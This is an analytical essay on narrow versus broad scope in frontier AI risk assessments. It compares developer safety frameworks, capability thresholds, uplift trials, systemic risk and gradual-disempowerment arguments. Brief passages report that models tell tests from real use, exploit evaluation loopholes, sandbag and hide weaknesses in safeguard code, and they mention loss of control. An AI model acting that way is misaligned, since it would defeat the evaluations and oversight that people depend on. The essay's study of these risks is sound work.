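# Narrow and Broad Scope in Frontier AI Risk Assessments

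## What a frontier AI risk assessment covers and when a threshold is usable

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, answer expert questions in biology and carry out long tasks for a user. In a risk assessment, the company that built such a model or a government body tries to work out what harm the model could lead to and what to do about it. Assessors differ considerably on scope, meaning which harms they cover and how far they follow the chain of causes from model to harm. A narrow assessment covers a few severe harms that assessors can trace to what a model can do, such as help with building a biological weapon. A broad assessment also includes effects that arise from how people, institutions and markets use many AI systems, such as discrimination or lost jobs.

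Developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on the severe risks they assess, the thresholds they use and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish their own, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that now have a published framework.

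### From a harm to a release decision

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes five stages from the risk standards of older industries: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The stages are easiest to follow through one example, the risk that a novice might use a model to make a biological weapon.

The assessor first names the harm and decides that it is bad enough to deserve special treatment. OpenAI selects its risks using five published criteria, and other companies have their own methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, but acknowledges that developers share no standard definition.

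The next step is a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, what tasks they would have to complete, and where an AI model could help them. Analysts can start from the catastrophe and work backwards, or start from the model's abilities and work forwards. According to the Forum, good threat modelling usually does both.

Some researchers go on to put numbers on the path. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one path as

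E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is this figure with the model minus the same figure without it, summed over all the paths. If an attacker has to get through several stages, P is the product of the chances of getting through each one. Suppose there are four stages and a novice has an even chance at each. P is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. A model that lifts a single stage to 80% brings P to 10%, so help at one bottleneck raises expected harm by 60% even if the number of attempts stays the same.

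The formula is easy to calculate, but its inputs are hard to obtain. Anterola and colleagues applied it to cyberattacks using assumed values as an illustration, and found the evidence on biology too limited to support a number. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also found no consensus among specialists on what the state of the art in risk modelling is.

Then the laboratory tests the model. It may score the model's answers to biology questions, ask experts to try to get dangerous help from it, or run a trial in which novices attempt a task with and without the model. The trial measures uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Testers need to see the model's best performance, since weak performance in testing can make a dangerous model look safe. Eliciting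 it has become more difficult. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with expert advisers from more than thirty countries and international organisations, that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed before release.

The laboratory compares the results with a capability threshold, a stated level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. In the wording METR reproduces, OpenAI's High threshold for biology, the lower of its two, is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice to create a known threat, judged against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold is uplift that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale", judged against a world without generative AI. OpenAI's wording is mostly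 about what the model can help someone do, while Google DeepMind's is mostly about the resulting harm. Anterola and colleagues found a similar difference in the two companies' thresholds for cyberattacks and noted that the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

Older industries set limits on risk itself. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour (Ziosi et al.). AI developers have no comparable record of accidents from which to calculate risk, so they use capability as a proxy for it.

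If the model reaches the threshold, the developer applies safeguards. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers that block harmful exchanges, and watch for misuse. It also protects the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy without those restrictions. The developer then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough for release, which the Frontier Model Forum treats as a separate threshold from the one for capability. It may release the model to everyone, release it to a limited group, or hold it back for now. Bengio and colleagues recount that several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies acted because they could not rule out the danger, which is a lower bar than showing that a novice would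 succeed.

### Two ways for scope to widen

An assessor can widen this procedure by adding kinds of harm to the list or by following each listed harm further along the chain of causes.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, divides the chain into three layers. At the capability layer, evaluators test the AI system and its technical parts in isolation. At the human interaction layer, they study people using it. At the systemic impact layer, they study the system's effects on society, the economy and the natural environment, including those that appear only when very many people use it.

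Their example is misinformation. A capability test can show how often a model produces false statements. Whether anyone believes those statements depends on who is reading and how clearly the product labels its output, so finding out requires a study of people. A test of the model also can't show whether trust in the media declines, because that depends on further factors, such as whether there are institutions that check facts and publish reliable information.

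The kind of harm and the length of the chain vary independently. An evaluator can study discrimination, which sounds like a broad topic, within the capability layer by looking for stereotypes in a model's output. Biological weapons are the standard narrow topic, but a trial with novices belongs to the human interaction layer, and a serious estimate of deaths would have to account for hospitals and public health. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed only the kinds of harm they covered. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects but kept a chapter on the labour market, which lies at the far end of the chain.

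Testing has historically concentrated on capability. In *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report that 85.6% of the existing evaluations in a wide survey tested capability, 9.1% tested human interaction and 5.3% tested systemic impact. The survey is three years old and predates most safety frameworks, so it is better evidence of the field's early practice than of its current practice. The reasons for the skew remain, though. Economies and societies are noisy, and a system's direct effects may not be known until after its release. Before then, an assessor has only forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies. Weidinger and Isaac assign each layer to the groups they think are well placed to work on it: capability mainly to model developers, human interaction to application makers and public authorities, and systemic impact to a wider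 group of public stakeholders.

### The two meanings of systemic risk

The phrase "systemic risk" is confusing because it has one meaning in European law and another in scholarship. The European Union's AI Act defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through negative effects on public health, security, fundamental rights and the like. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) gives the full definition. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of individual models, and it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

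Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the other meaning to the study of banking, where it is the risk that a whole system breaks down, as when one bank's failure brings down others that depend on it. This risk depends on how the parts are connected. If hundreds of employers and lenders rely on one biased model, its errors spread through both hiring and credit, even if the model is far from the frontier.

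A model can present a systemic risk in one sense but not the other. A very capable model that helps one person make a weapon presents a systemic risk in the legal sense, even if no failure cascades between institutions. A less capable model embedded in critical infrastructure may present one in the scholarly sense but fall outside the legal definition. For this reason, Hacker and colleagues consider the Act's definition too narrow. Bengio and colleagues are closer to the scholarly usage when they class labour-market effects as systemic risks.

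### When a threshold is usable

An assessment of any scope does little good unless its result can change what somebody does. A threshold is actionable if it meets four conditions:

1. Its authors defined it before the results came in.
2. Assessors can measure whether events or a model have reached it.
3. Reaching it leads to a specific action.
4. The action falls to an actor that is able to carry it out.

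Thresholds in published frameworks do not always meet these conditions. Google DeepMind once set a threshold for models that speed up AI research, defined as progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. Zhu found that the next version dropped the figure and the dates and referred only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Under that wording, two careful evaluators could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold. The EU's Code of Practice, which elaborates the AI Act's duties for developers, calls for measurable risk tiers. Even so, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies on safety, found that the frameworks of five large developers sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority. Without clear authority, a developer may establish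 that a model has crossed a threshold and still have nobody responsible for stopping the release.

A threshold can meet all four conditions and still make no difference, perhaps because no model ever comes near it. Evaluating any framework therefore also means checking whether a result has ever triggered the threshold and, if so, what the developer did differently because of it.

In a hypothetical trial, a laboratory recruits 200 people with only basic knowledge of biology and asks them to carry out a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model. Before the trial, the laboratory set its threshold in writing at a difference of ten percentage points in the success rate. If the threshold is reached, the laboratory will withhold the model until it has added safeguards against biological misuse. Ten people succeed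 without the model and 25 succeed with it, a difference of 15 percentage points.

With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 points to about 25, so the laboratory should also have said whether it would compare the central estimate or the bottom of the range with the threshold. A larger trial would narrow the range. It is also fair to doubt how much a stand-in task reveals about real weapons, though a more realistic task would reduce that doubt. The trial tests one identifiable model, and the company that controls the model's release gets the result beforehand.

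Now suppose that many firms adopt AI over two years and unemployment rises from 4% to 6%. A threshold, such as a rise of two percentage points, is no harder to define in advance than it was in the trial. Statistical offices already measure unemployment, and have done so for much longer than anyone has measured uplift. But they cannot readily measure how much of the rise is due to AI, because there is no second economy without AI to serve as a control group. Higher interest rates or a slump in trade may account for part of the rise, and the firms will have bought AI from several developers, so nobody can say that a particular model has reached the threshold.

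The threshold therefore also does worse on the remaining conditions. By the time the figure is available, the models have been on the market for years, and a developer that withdrew one would mostly send its customers to a competitor. Governments, not developers, set unemployment benefits and run national retraining schemes. A government could also avoid much of the problem of establishing cause by committing to pay benefits for longer once unemployment passes 6%, whatever the reason for the rise. That threshold would meet all four conditions, but it would not help a company decide whether to release its next model.

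## The case for assessing a few severe capabilities

A company can act on the result of an uplift trial before it releases a model, but next year's unemployment figures will come too late for that. The industry's case for narrow assessment starts from this difference. Meta (2025) made the case in its *Frontier AI Framework* in February, and OpenAI (2025) made it in April in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published in June, sets out the reasoning that the two companies share with other large developers.

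None of them proposes to ignore other harms. Meta calls its framework one component of a wider governance programme, OpenAI says its other safety work covers many risks that are less severe, and the Forum describes the frameworks as extra scrutiny on top of ordinary risk management. They disagree with broad assessors about which harms belong in the one procedure that can stop a release.

### Why keep the list short

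The simplest argument is that the largest potential harms deserve the most attention. OpenAI set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude". Meta worried about diluting its efforts, so it preferred to concentrate on the most urgent catastrophes rather than "a wide range of theoretical risks" that its technology might never pose. The Frontier Model Forum points out that governments and older industries also single out the worst cases. Britain's National Risk Register, for instance, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage.

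However, a harm that could kill more people in a single event is not always the larger risk. Suppose one harm has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 10,000 people, while another kills 100 people every year in many small accidents. The first has an expected toll of 10 deaths a year, so a company that allocated attention by expected deaths would start with the accidents. It would need a further reason to put the catastrophe first, such as the Forum's observation that extreme risks usually lack adequate warning signs, so developers may have no time to react. A company can learn from the first few small accidents and correct the cause, but it may not get that chance with a pandemic.

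A developer can also test for a capability before release. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, compares the scores with thresholds set in advance, and can follow up with slower work such as laboratory studies. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might bypass the refusals.

Meta explained how a test of this kind can support a conclusion about a whole catastrophe. A biological attack requires many steps, and much of the process has nothing to do with AI. Meta therefore picks an essential part of the process and tests whether the model would "uniquely enable" it. If the model would not, that part remains a barrier and the attack fails, whatever happens at the other stages. The assessor can reach this conclusion without modeling hospitals, police forces or public opinion.

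The inference works in only one direction, because other barriers may remain after a model gets somebody past this one. Meta undertook to pause development in that case while it looked for them. A reassuring result also depends on the step being essential and the test being thorough. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. Meta now relies less on the argument. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to the 2025 document, Meta mainly assesses whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, and it tries to simulate the whole path.

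A developer controls its model, so it can act on the results of an assessment. OpenAI sets different requirements for two levels of capability. High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI will not deploy a model at this level until it has sufficient safeguards. Critical capability opens a new route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. It also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. In August 2026, the company paused some internal work on a model called Astra because it could not rule out Critical capability in cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

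No developer controls its competitors' models, though. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its requirements if another company releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it concluded that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledged the change publicly, and stayed more protective than the other company. The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers who measure each model against those already on the market may produce "risk creep". If each new model may add up to 5% to the existing risk, five releases in a row can raise it by about 28% without breaking the rule.

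The last argument for a short list is that outsiders can check it. OpenAI promises to publish, for major deployments, what it tested, the results in each category and the reasoning behind its decision. It tracks three categories with two thresholds each, so a reader has six determinations to look for. A company that listed forty harms without thresholds could satisfy the same reader with general assurances. Outside groups already check the frameworks. METR compared twelve published policies component by component, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Stelling and her colleagues also note that new laws increasingly write the frameworks into reporting requirements, so a failure to comply may come to matter more.

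A company can limit its list to a few capabilities and still make vague promises about them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, objects that OpenAI never states how confident it must be that its safeguards work. An outsider can confirm that the company wrote a report on its safeguards, but has no standard for judging them inadequate.

### OpenAI's five criteria

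OpenAI uses five criteria to decide what goes on the list, based partly on four that Meta had published two months earlier. A capability that creates a risk meeting all five becomes a Tracked Category. OpenAI then measures that capability for each covered deployment and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. A capability that doesn't meet all five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm may become a Research Category, which has lighter requirements.

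The risk must be *plausible*, meaning that someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm. OpenAI sets no minimum probability for plausibility. The Frontier Model Forum says a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely, but cautions developers against becoming too speculative.

It must be *measurable*, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for the harm. A quiz on textbook biology would be a poor test if people who did well on it were no closer to making a weapon.

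The harm must be *severe*, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The economic threshold is especially high. A cyberattack that cost $60 billion would count as catastrophic on Britain's risk register but fall short of OpenAI's definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, uses far lower thresholds and covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

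The harm must also be *net new*, meaning that it could not have been caused at the same scale, by the same kind of actor or at the same cost with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI. States made biological weapons long before language models existed, so the weapon itself is not new, but a novice's ability to make one would be.

Finally, the harm must be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that either people feel it as soon as it occurs or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

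The three published lists are close to one another, with one exception.

| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meta, February 2025 | Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Plausible | Credible pathway to extreme harm |
| Measurable | No separate criterion, but a plausible risk needs a scenario that Meta can simulate | No equivalent |
| Severe | Catastrophic | Severity and scale |
| Net new | Net new | Heightened marginal risk |
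| Instantaneous or irremediable | Instantaneous or irremediable | Velocity and irreversibility |

The Forum describes the risks for which safety frameworks are most useful, and it can do so without considering whether those risks can be measured. OpenAI has to run the tests, and it requires a risk to be measurable before including it.

Using these criteria, OpenAI chose three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI's ability to speed up AI research. It removed persuasion from the framework because it thought the risks did not fit. The list may change again. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026 because the existing version, most of which dates from 2023, no longer suited the systems the company was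 building.

### Biological weapons and nuclear weapons

Biological weapons pass all five tests, though some more easily than others. OpenAI can describe a path in five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Its tests of models follow these stages and cover the sensitive information a weapon-maker would need, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work, and whether the model can use tools for tasks such as ordering precursor materials online. OpenAI estimates that a novel agent as dangerous as those American public health authorities put in their top class could kill millions of people. The harm would count as new if novices could cause it.

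A novel agent that spreads quickly meets the last criterion most easily, since OpenAI expects few defences against it to be available. A known agent is a less clear case because doctors may already have a vaccine or drug for it. But many people could still die before treatment reached them, which is enough for the harm to count as immediately felt.

OpenAI puts chemical and biological weapons in the same category but does less testing specific to chemical weapons. It considers biological threats potentially more severe, so it prioritizes biological tests and uses the results as indicators for both.

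The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked nuclear weapons and radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Version 2 moved both to the Research Categories. OpenAI explained that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but that the expertise needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified. A builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI concluded that, because of the resources and legal controls involved, nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context".

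This explanation combines a point about likelihood with a point about measurement. The scarcity of fissile material affects likelihood, since a model can explain a bomb design but cannot supply uranium. Suppose a group has one chance in a thousand of getting the material, and a model raises its chance of mastering everything else from 50% to 80%. The group's overall chance of success rises from 0.05% to 0.08%. Such a small increase is a reasonable ground for ranking the risk lower, but it does not settle the question. If the bomb killed 100,000 people, the extra 0.03 percentage points would mean 30 more expected deaths per attempt.

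Secrecy makes nuclear risk harder to measure but doesn't make nuclear weapons less dangerous. Without classified knowledge, a company would struggle to write realistic test questions or mark the answers. OpenAI's stated conclusion is about what it can study, so measurability seems to have strongly influenced its decision about scope, even though the possible harm was extreme.

OpenAI builds safeguards against dangerous requests about weapons and tests how reliably its models refuse them. These tests measure how often a model refuses, but show little about how much it would help someone who got past the refusals. If a model turns out to have meaningful nuclear capability, OpenAI plans to strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the American government.

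Putting nuclear weapons back on a list has not produced a threshold for them either. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI includes nuclear and radiological attacks in the weapons category, then repeats, almost word for word, that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. The category has three capability tiers. The upper two, where a model gives novices or experts serious help, cover only biological and chemical threats.

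The scope of the assessment depends on the assessor's access as well as on the state of the science, because "measurable" in the criteria means measurable by OpenAI or by somebody willing to share a test with it. A government laboratory whose staff hold security clearances could write and mark tests that OpenAI cannot.

### Does the method favour what is easy to test?

Critics' main objection, based on the nuclear case, is that whether a good test exists depends on past research, funding and access to secrets, which have little to do with how dangerous something is. If a researcher devised a reliable test tomorrow, a risk could move up OpenAI's list even though the danger had not increased. A company that selects risks for measurability will tend to track the ones it already understands best.

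Several of the other Research Categories make the objection more pressing. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in safety tests than in real use. Another covers a model's ability and tendency to undermine its safeguards, for example by hiding weaknesses in their code. If a model could do either well, OpenAI would have reason to doubt that model's results in all three Tracked Categories. Yet OpenAI keeps these abilities in the lower tier, partly because the science of measuring them is immature.

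Critics also object that the fifth criterion excludes slow harms by definition. Meta acknowledges in the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* that some catastrophic harms unfold gradually or allow a partial remedy, and it leaves them to its other safety processes. Under the criterion's wording, a slow harm can still qualify if nothing feasible would remedy it, but nearly every slow harm has some conceivable remedy. If a law could reverse the damage, an assessor can call the harm remediable even when no legislature is likely to pass one, and so exclude it however many people it affects.

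Defenders can reply that the criteria suit the release decisions a framework has to guide. A threshold doesn't help with those decisions without a test, because a company that cannot tell safe models from dangerous ones has to withhold all of them or none. Speed matters too, because courts, governments and the company have time to respond to a harm that builds up over years, whereas a fast one has to be prevented in advance. This is a good reason for the company to deal with fast harms first, but a weaker one for leaving slow harms to others, unless someone else has taken responsibility for them.

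The Research Categories are the other part of the reply. OpenAI commits to developing threat models for them, working on better measurement and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. Some of these categories also affect how it handles the risks it does track. If it finds that a model can sandbag, it plans either to use a testing method that overcomes the sandbagging or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. If a model can undermine safeguards, the case for those safeguards must still be sound given that ability.

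A risk can also get higher priority once somebody finds a way to measure it. Meta's 2025 framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and its successor added loss of control, where people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. Meta looked for failures in its ability to evaluate a system before deployment and monitor it afterwards, both of which it already depends on. It did not try to list every catastrophe that might follow, and it left other threat models for further research.

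That route may not help with nuclear weapons, because the obstacle is access, which more research by OpenAI would not remove. OpenAI reviews the Research Categories periodically but has set no deadline for promoting them, so a risk could remain there indefinitely. It has also given them no High or Critical thresholds.

OpenAI's treatment of self-improvement suggests that it could be more flexible about ease of testing. One indicator for the Critical level is that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, so the company could confirm it only after those months had passed. The High level, an effect equal to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineering assistant, also leaves a lot to judgement. OpenAI tracked the category anyway, which counts against the charge that ease of testing always decides what it tracks. It also makes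 the nuclear decision harder to defend, because a rough threshold might have been possible there too.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* confirms that OpenAI already acts without a firm measurement when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. So far, OpenAI has described this caution only for risks that have thresholds. If it extended the same caution to nuclear weapons, it would presume that a sufficiently advanced model was dangerous until testers with security clearances showed otherwise. This would delay the release of some harmless models, and OpenAI would depend on a government being willing to test them.

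## The case for assessing effects on society

Under OpenAI's criteria, the company tests one model at a time to find out what somebody could do with it. Advocates of broad assessment mostly accept that such tests are worth running, but they object that a risk assessment should cover harm to people, not just the properties of a model. Much of what determines that harm lies outside the model, and often outside the company that built it.

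### What a test score leaves out

Risk standards distinguish a risk from its sources, which can give rise to it alone or in combination. Ziosi and colleagues treat a model's capabilities as one source among several. Others include the tools and access users have, the setting in which they use the model, and the model's propensities, such as a tendency to invent facts. Company frameworks concentrate on capabilities, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that evaluation results "alone cannot express risk".

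Expected harm is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. A capability test informs P, but N depends on how many people want to do harm, and h depends on hospitals, police and vaccine stocks. Suppose someone attempts a biological attack once a year and a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 2%. The model adds one expected death a year in a country that would contain the outbreak at 100 deaths, and 100 in a country where the same outbreak would kill 10,000, although the test score is the same in both cases.

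*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) also argues that tests before release have limited power to predict risk. Two of its four authors contributed while working at GitHub and Microsoft, so this criticism also comes from within the industry.

The argument is weaker when a model does badly on a test. Assessors need facts about the world to interpret a high score. But by Meta's reasoning about essential steps, they can clear a model for one kind of harm on the basis of a low score, whatever the state of the hospitals, provided that testers gave the model the tools and computing time that real users will have.

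### Harm that no single model causes

A framework's definition of catastrophe can also exclude some harms before any testing begins. Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation that is "directly caused by an AI model and wouldn't have occurred without it". *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) objects to the focus on a single model and to the word "directly".

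Several models could together exceed the threshold for catastrophe even if each stays below it. An attacker might combine models that testers had separately found safe, or automation might spread through many industries until the accumulated damage was catastrophic. AI can also be an important but indirect cause of harm, for example if governments race to build AI for cyberwarfare and the rivalry leads to attacks on power stations.

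The second half of Anthropic's definition also has a problem when several models are equally capable. If an attacker needed one of three such models but could have used any of them, the attack would have gone ahead without any particular one, so none of the three meets the definition.

Later frameworks set looser requirements for causation. OpenAI's plausibility criterion would admit an indirect path to harm, so the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable now accounts for more of the exclusions.

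Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how models interact and using statistical tools to trace long causal chains, but concedes that both would be difficult. Simulation results might not carry over to the real world, and predicting indirect effects over many years is very complex.

An invented example shows how the gap arises. A country suffers 1,000 serious cyberattacks a year. Ten developers each release a model that raises the number of attacks by 0.4%, or four a year. Every developer has promised to withhold any model that would raise the number by at least 1%, or ten a year, so all ten models pass. Together they add about 40 attacks a year, a rise of 4%, or slightly more if the effects compound.

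All ten developers in the example kept their promises and measured correctly. The total still exceeds what any of them would have allowed from its own model, because the rule limits each model's effect but not their combined effect. A hundred models that each stayed just under 1% could double the number of attacks. The Frontier Model Forum's "risk creep" depends on a moving baseline, but this problem arises even though all ten developers use the same fixed one.

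The sum assumes that the effects add up. If the same criminals use whichever model is cheapest, the ten models are substitutes and the true rise may be close to 0.4%. If criminals use one model to find a weakness and another to write the deceptive email, the rise could exceed 4%. Hacker and colleagues also describe how institutions could rely on models that were trained on similar data and fail at the same moment. The average harm might then look modest until such a failure occurred.

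A single developer may still be unable to measure or prevent the total. If attacks occur independently, a country that averages 1,000 a year will typically see that number vary by about 32 by chance. One developer's four extra attacks would be undetectable in the statistics, and even the combined 40 would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. A developer that withdrew its model would prevent at most four attacks, and fewer if its users switched to a competitor.

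An authority that could examine all ten models would be better placed to limit their combined effect. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats a developer's risk tolerance as a budget to divide among different capabilities, and a regulator could apply the same idea to a whole industry. A shared budget of 1%, split equally, would allow each developer 0.1%, and all ten models would fail. The regulator would still need a way to estimate effects that small, and would have to divide the budget again whenever another developer entered the industry.

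*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) identifies another problem with leaving the calculation to the companies. It is unclear whether a company's baseline should include its competitors' systems. If companies also consider the harm they expect from competitors' future models, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### Which risks exist and which models to regulate

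A regulator adding up the total would have to count every contributing model, including any that its rules do not cover. Hacker and colleagues argue that lawmakers should decide separately which risks exist and which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act combines the two decisions, because its definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

Hacker and his co-authors consider several readings of "specific". They would prefer a broader reading, but they think the law best supports one in which the most advanced models must make a risk significantly larger than less advanced models do. A large risk that old and new models pose equally would not qualify. A model could also lose its classification because a competitor had released a stronger one, even if people kept using the older model in the same way.

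Supporters of a broad scope would define systemic risk by the harm and how it spreads, then set separate thresholds to determine which developers have legal duties. Those thresholds might depend on training compute, benchmark results, release date or company size. Lawmakers could have good practical reasons for them, such as sparing small firms, giving companies a clear rule or concentrating enforcement where it matters most. But models outside the thresholds are not necessarily harmless. Image generators well behind the frontier, for example, have produced fake nude pictures of real people.

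Supporters of narrow assessment can accept most of this. A regulator could recognise discrimination as a systemic risk in the scholarly sense and still impose testing duties only on frontier developers. But it could no longer treat a harm's absence from the rules as evidence that the harm is unimportant. This issue also divided negotiators of the EU's Code of Practice. Bengio and colleagues report that a minority of company frameworks go beyond weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy to cover unlawful discrimination at scale and child sexual exploitation.

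### Catastrophes that build up slowly

The harms so far have been events that people could count. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) raises the possibility that disruption from AI will instead come as a cascade of different harms without clear boundaries between them. Two philosophical accounts describe how such a process could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

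*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, many AI systems first do limited damage in different places. The damage spreads from one part of society to another, such as from labour markets to politics, and disturbances from different sources amplify one another. Society becomes less able to correct itself, until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

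The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, unemployment and lost rights have already weakened many countries when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments busy with their own crises cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts then grow into wars.

The trigger is a cyberattack, which every narrow framework is meant to prevent. A developer that stopped it would have prevented this collapse, but the countries would still be fragile, and the next shock might have nothing to do with AI. Narrow assessment addresses some of the triggers in such a scenario but does not measure how well society could withstand them.

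One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The reply is only partly convincing, because the same connections helped researchers develop vaccines and distribute them abroad within about a year.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process that needs no collapse at all. Their argument has six premises:

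1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work and thought to function.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
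5. The systems affect one another, so losing influence over one makes it harder to keep influence over the rest.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and may eventually be unable to meet their basic needs.

This can happen even if no AI system seeks power and each one does exactly what its owner asked. Companies and governments adopt AI because those that refuse fall behind.

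To support the second premise, Kulveit's group point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy and that about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. For the third, they cite the history of states funded mainly by oil revenue, where governments depend less on taxpayers and citizens tend to take less part in politics. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position. It could share the money with everyone, but citizens would then rely for their income on a state that no longer depended on them.

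The argument depends most on the third premise, and the evidence for it is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state's need for its citizens' taxes cannot be the only thing that keeps it responsive to them. The last premise also holds only if nobody reverses the process while they still can.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both accounts for including feedback that makes the risks worse but leaving out feedback that would slow them, such as protest, political conflict and changes in public opinion. Citing a historian of military technology, Jedlička says that an invention opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. Kulveit and his co-authors partly anticipated this objection. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which would make resistance harder.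 Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, though the long-term trend in her model is towards greater fragility.

The criticism is a reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but it doesn't support narrow assessment. Jedlička expects serious social conflict, which just the anticipation of very advanced AI might set off, and testing a model's abilities wouldn't detect that risk either.

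### Indicators and missing limits

A critic could accept all the premises and still object that an assessor would not know how to apply them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reasonably proposes that several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold. A warning that society is becoming fragile does not meet this standard because it doesn't specify what measurement would show that a limit has been passed.

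The original accounts do not specify a threshold. Kasirzadeh often refers to critical thresholds but leaves their values to later work. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points for human influence among the open questions. Seventeen months later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still called for a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment, even within the narrower field of military AI.

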